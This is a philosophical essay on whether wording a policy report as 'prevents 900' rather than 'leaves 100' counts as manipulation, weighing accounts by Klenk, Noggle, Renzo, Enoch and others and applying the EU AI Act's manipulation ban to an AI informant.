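In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is negligent influence. He thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to what manipulators intend and too little to what they fail to care about. On his view, manipulators choose a way of influencing someone without caring whether it *reveals reasons*, which roughly means helping the person recognize a reason they have and act on it. He compares this to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

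Klenk's main argument is that theories that define manipulation by an aim to mislead can't explain some clear cases. In one example, a politician wins an election by giving voters good arguments for protecting the environment. The politician doesn't care about the environment and uses the arguments only because they work. Klenk thinks this is manipulation, although nobody has reasoned badly. In another, a cafeteria manager displays healthy food prominently so that students will eat it. If they pick it for poor reasons, that is at most a side effect the manager accepts. If manipulation required aiming at poor reasoning, almost everyone who nudges people could offer the excuse that they merely foresaw it.

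Klenk turns his account into two conditions that a speaker must meet to avoid manipulating people:

1. If the chosen method hadn't revealed reasons to the audience, the speaker would have chosen a different one.
2. If the speaker had chosen some other method, that method would have revealed reasons too.

Klenk adds the second condition because some methods reveal reasons whatever the speaker cares about. If someone could influence Mr Spock only through written proofs, their method would always reveal reasons, but Klenk doesn't think this should rule out manipulation.

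The first condition is a counterfactual test concerning readers' understanding instead of their votes. Suppose an examiner leaves the vote forecasts unchanged but tells the informant that hardly anyone who reads "prevents 900" can say how many accidents would remain. An informant that cares about revealing reasons will change the wording, while a clerk who only follows the house style will keep it and so fail the condition. By this test, the clerk manipulates the public even though the clerk has no interest in the vote.

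On the other hand, a campaigner can meet both conditions by considering only wordings that readers understand well and picking whichever of these wins the most votes. It seems odd to call the clerk a manipulator but not this campaigner, though perhaps no odder than preferring a lawyer who argues honestly for a client to a judge who doesn't listen.

The conditions are probably too broad. Suppose a shy man mumbles directions to a stranger, and would have mumbled them even if the stranger couldn't make out a word. He fails the first condition, but he isn't manipulating anyone. A later description of the account, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022), avoids this result by requiring that manipulators choose their means *because* it is effective in getting people to believe, feel or want something. The shy man doesn't mumble for that reason, and the clerk doesn't write "prevents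 900" for that reason either. This version is more plausible, and it doesn't count the clerk as a manipulator.

Even if the clerk counts as a manipulator, Klenk doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. Parents often get small children to do things without giving reasons, and lovers may manipulate each other innocently. Manipulation is wrong where the setting calls for persuasion, and an official report before a vote is surely such a setting.

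### Definitions that still need an aim

Moti Gorin, whom the encyclopedia quotes, describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". The clerk knows that "prevents 900" will win votes that "leaves 100" wouldn't, and that at least some of those extra votes may be unrelated to the rule's merits. If "deliberately" just means "knowingly", the clerk fits the description. But the word more naturally implies that the speaker chose for the influence not to track reasons, and the clerk made no such choice. The word "intentional" in Hanna's definition is ambiguous in the same way.

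Renzo's definition clears the clerk more easily, because the clerk isn't trying to make anybody fall short and has no plan that depends on how readers reason. It may also clear the campaigner. Like Klenk's cafeteria manager, a campaigner who wants votes may not want anybody to reason badly. Renzo could reply that the campaigner's plan depends on bad reasoning. If the extra votes come from readers giving the phrase more weight than it deserves, then that mistake is the campaigner's means of getting them, and people intend their means. In Renzo's words, the manipulator exploits people's capacity to act on reasons and puts it at the service of the manipulator's own ends.

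### What if the framing leaves people better informed?

Robert Noggle's *Mistake Account* (2025) focuses more on the effect on the audience. As the encyclopedia explains it, manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, or an *akratic* choice, one that people make against their better judgement. Noggle uses akratic choices to account for nagging and other kinds of pressure. On this view, manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad.

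If similar rules usually prevent 700 accidents in 1,000, the campaigner's favourite phrase, "prevents 900", gives people more accurate beliefs than "leaves 100", which wrongly suggests that the rule is weak. If "prevents 900" causes no other mistake, the campaigner hasn't manipulated them, even if the campaigner only wanted votes and would have been just as happy to mislead them. A clerk who wrote "leaves 100" because house style required it would cause a mistake without wanting to.

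Whether this clerk is a manipulator depends on whether manipulation requires *trying* to induce the mistake. In an earlier theory, from 1996, Noggle defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern those states, and the clerk makes no such attempt. If inducing a mistake is enough, the account covers too much. Any wording will probably give somebody the wrong idea, so an informant choosing the wording that misleads the fewest readers would still be manipulating those few.

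Someone can hold a true belief and still have made a mistake. Noggle's 1996 theory also had a norm for attention, which people violate if they dwell on something that isn't very relevant to their choice. A voter might correctly conclude that the rule is safer than most, then vote for it without thinking about what it costs, because the phrase "prevents 900" kept their attention on accidents.

Klenk makes a related point about Shakespeare's Othello, whom Iago tricks into believing that his wife is unfaithful. Even if she had been, Othello could have complained that he came to a true belief in a bad way. Voters might make the same complaint, even though their belief about the rule was true, if they took the phrase as an impartial office's honest summary and then learned that the office had been campaigning.

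The table below applies these accounts to two speakers who both write "prevents 900". One, a campaigner, would use any accurate phrase that won votes, whether or not it helped people understand the rule. The other, a clerk, foresees the extra votes but doesn't care about them or about how the phrase works.

| Account | Does the campaigner manipulate? | Does the clerk manipulate? |
|---|---|---|
| Baron: an aim to influence, plus recklessness | Yes | No, because there is no aim |
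| Manne: an aim, perhaps an unconscious one | Probably | Only if the clerk has a hidden aim |
| Klenk: not caring whether the method reveals reasons | Yes | Yes by the two conditions; no if the method must be chosen for its effect |
| Gorin: deliberately failing to track reasons | Probably | Only if "deliberately" means "knowingly" |
| Hanna: intentional use of nonrational means that make deliberation worse | Yes, if the phrase makes deliberation worse | Unclear |
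| Renzo: interfering in order to make people fall short | Yes, if the plan depends on their falling short | No |
| Noggle: inducing a mistake | Only if readers make one | Only if readers make one and no attempt is needed |

It may not matter much which of these definitions is correct. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right that people have. If so, the clerk's critics can leave the definition unsettled and ask what the voters were entitled to, which may depend on who was informing them.

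### Do public offices get less of an excuse?

David Enoch argues in *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State* (2007) that the distinction between intending harm and merely foreseeing it has no moral significance in itself when a state is acting, whatever significance it has for individuals. He is suspicious of the distinction in general, partly because of which questions seem appropriate when deciding what to do. If someone already knows how many people will die under each option, it would be strange to then ask whether the deaths will be a means or a side effect, or "but how many of them will be killed by me?" Enoch finds questions like these particularly inappropriate when a state is deciding.

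It is also hard to say what a state intends. Philosophers disagree about whether states have minds, and Enoch suspects that people often first decide what a state is responsible for and then say that it intended the result. Smaller institutions raise the same problem. Suppose five officials approve "prevents 900", two because it is short, two because they want the rule to pass, and one because they want to leave work. There may be no good answer to what the office intended, and so no way to tell whether it has the clerk's excuse. Seana Shiffrin has suggested understanding intentions more objectively, for instance as the rationale for an act. This would help an office that has written down the reasons for its house style, although Enoch says he isn't sure what such intentions are.

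In *Personal Morality and Political Justice*, the law professor Daryl Levinson explains why a state might be more responsible than an individual for harm it foresees or fails to prevent but does not intend. He argues that if people were as responsible for such harm as for harm they intend, they would have little room for their own projects and relationships. A state has no life of its own to protect and exists only to serve its citizens, so Levinson, citing Enoch, thinks that limiting its responsibility in the same way is misplaced. States can also prevent far more harm than individuals can. Levinson compares the state to a lifeguard at a crowded beach, who may be liable for not attempting to rescue a drowning swimmer even though nobody blames the whole crowd.

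American constitutional law mostly takes the opposite view. Levinson says courts typically hold the government responsible only for harms it inflicts intentionally, so a policy that predictably worsens inequality is acceptable if that wasn't its purpose. He thinks the law has borrowed a standard designed for ordinary people.

Both of his arguments apply to an office that reports on the accident rule. It has no private life for a second figure to disrupt, and it can correct the framing effect better than anyone else because it has the forecasts. The arguments don't apply to every informant that addresses a whole public. A newspaper columnist may have as many readers as the office, but she also has her own opinions to express. A company whose AI system answers the public's questions falls between the two. It has its own interests to pursue, but it may have as much power as the office to correct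 the effect.

Enoch's conclusion works better for some effects than for others. If "prevents 900" makes people misunderstand the rule, that is bad whatever the office was aiming at, and it would be a poor excuse for the office to say that it had only foreseen the misunderstanding. The swing in the vote is different, because it isn't clearly a harm at all. It may become objectionable only when the office is trying to bring it about. An official who wonders, "Am I choosing this phrase to get the rule through?" isn't asking a strange question, and we would probably like officials to ask it more often. (Enoch himself says it isn't clear that his test applies to questions about one's own state of mind.)

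Dropping the distinction could even encourage the office to campaign for the rule. If the office is as responsible for what it foresees as for what it intends, then writing "leaves 100" makes it responsible for 900 accidents that the rule would have prevented. It might conclude that it has a duty to get the rule passed. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule reached a similar conclusion in 2006, when they argued that a government may be obliged to execute murderers if executions deter enough murders. Carol Steiker objected that they had missed the difference between what a government does on purpose and what it doesn't. Enoch partly shares their intuition but thinks they didn't realize how radical it was. The office can reply that it is supposed to leave the decision to the voters. That is a good reply, but it depends on what the office's job is, which Enoch's argument doesn't settle.

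### The objective or the effect

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act (2024), which has applied since February 2025, bans certain AI systems that work "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. Someone who sells or uses such a system therefore can't escape the ban just by showing that the distortion wasn't the objective.

But the ban has several other conditions, all of which must hold. The system must use subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. And this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others.

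An AI informant that wrote "prevents 900" would probably not break this rule. The phrase isn't subliminal, since everyone can read it. It might be manipulative, but the word "purposefully" seems to require an aim. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 weaken that requirement by accepting that a system may pick up manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending it to. Even so, it would be hard to show that an accurate figure appreciably impairs anyone's ability to decide. It is also unclear what to compare the phrase with when judging whether a decision is one the reader "wouldn't otherwise have taken". A reader who supports the rule being described after reading "prevents 900" might have opposed it after reading "leaves 100" but not after seeing both figures.

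The harm condition applies differently to the two phrases. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. "Leaves 100" could meet the condition because defeating the rule would lead to 900 more accidents, but "prevents 900" could meet it only if the rule did serious damage of some other kind. Swaying a vote isn't obviously a significant harm in itself. The Act is therefore a poor guide to what is wrong with the campaigner's conduct, which would be just as objectionable if the rule were harmless.

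Foresight still matters under the Act. According to its recitals, which explain its purpose, nobody needs to have intended the harm, but an intention to distort behaviour may not be presumed if the distortion comes from factors outside the system that its provider or user couldn't control and may not have been able to foresee. An informant with a table of forecasts can't rely on this exception, because it chose its words and could foresee their effects.

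### What the clerk owes

Even if the clerk isn't a manipulator and hasn't broken any law, the public can still ask why the report said "prevents 900". Being answerable for the phrase's effect means owing them a reason for choosing it, given what the clerk knew it would do.

Some reasons for going ahead despite a foreseen effect are better than others. If the man tells his neighbours that he mowed at six because a storm was due at seven and the grass was already up to his knees, they may still be annoyed, but he has given them a reason that takes their sleep into account. If he says that he always mows at six on Sundays, he has explained why it happened without giving them any reason to put up with it. "The office always reports the accidents prevented" is an answer of the second kind. It becomes more like the first if the clerk can add that using the same format every time lets readers compare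 rules.

Consistency is a reason to use the same format in every report, but the office could consistently give both figures. If doing so would take one more phrase and remove most of the framing effect, the clerk needs to explain why the office doesn't do it. There may be a good reason, such as a form with room for only one number. If there isn't, the clerk or the office has been careless with the vote.

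People don't owe reasons for everything they foresee. If a phrase makes readers slightly more likely to remember a figure, they have nothing to object to and so no claim to an explanation. The claim is stronger when the effect decides something important and the speaker could easily have reduced it. It also depends on the relationship between the speaker and the audience. Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of such a relationship, and the same idea helps to explain what counts as a good answer. A road safety charity can answer that it wanted a proposed rule to pass, because its supporters expect it to campaign, but an office that voters rely on for the facts can't.

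When the speaker is an AI system, the company that trained it may have to answer for its framing. The encyclopedia raises a similar possibility about manipulation, that an algorithm is manipulative if its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it from influencing people manipulatively. A system may be unable to explain its wording reliably, but the company can be expected to know what it rewarded the system for and whether anyone checked how its wording affected people.

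A bad answer from the clerk doesn't turn the report into manipulation after the fact. Manipulation and carelessness also call for different responses. If the office was manipulating voters, they have reason to distrust its other reports, even those whose wording looks innocent. If it was only careless, it should print the missing figure, change its house style and, if the vote hasn't happened yet, send a corrected notice.
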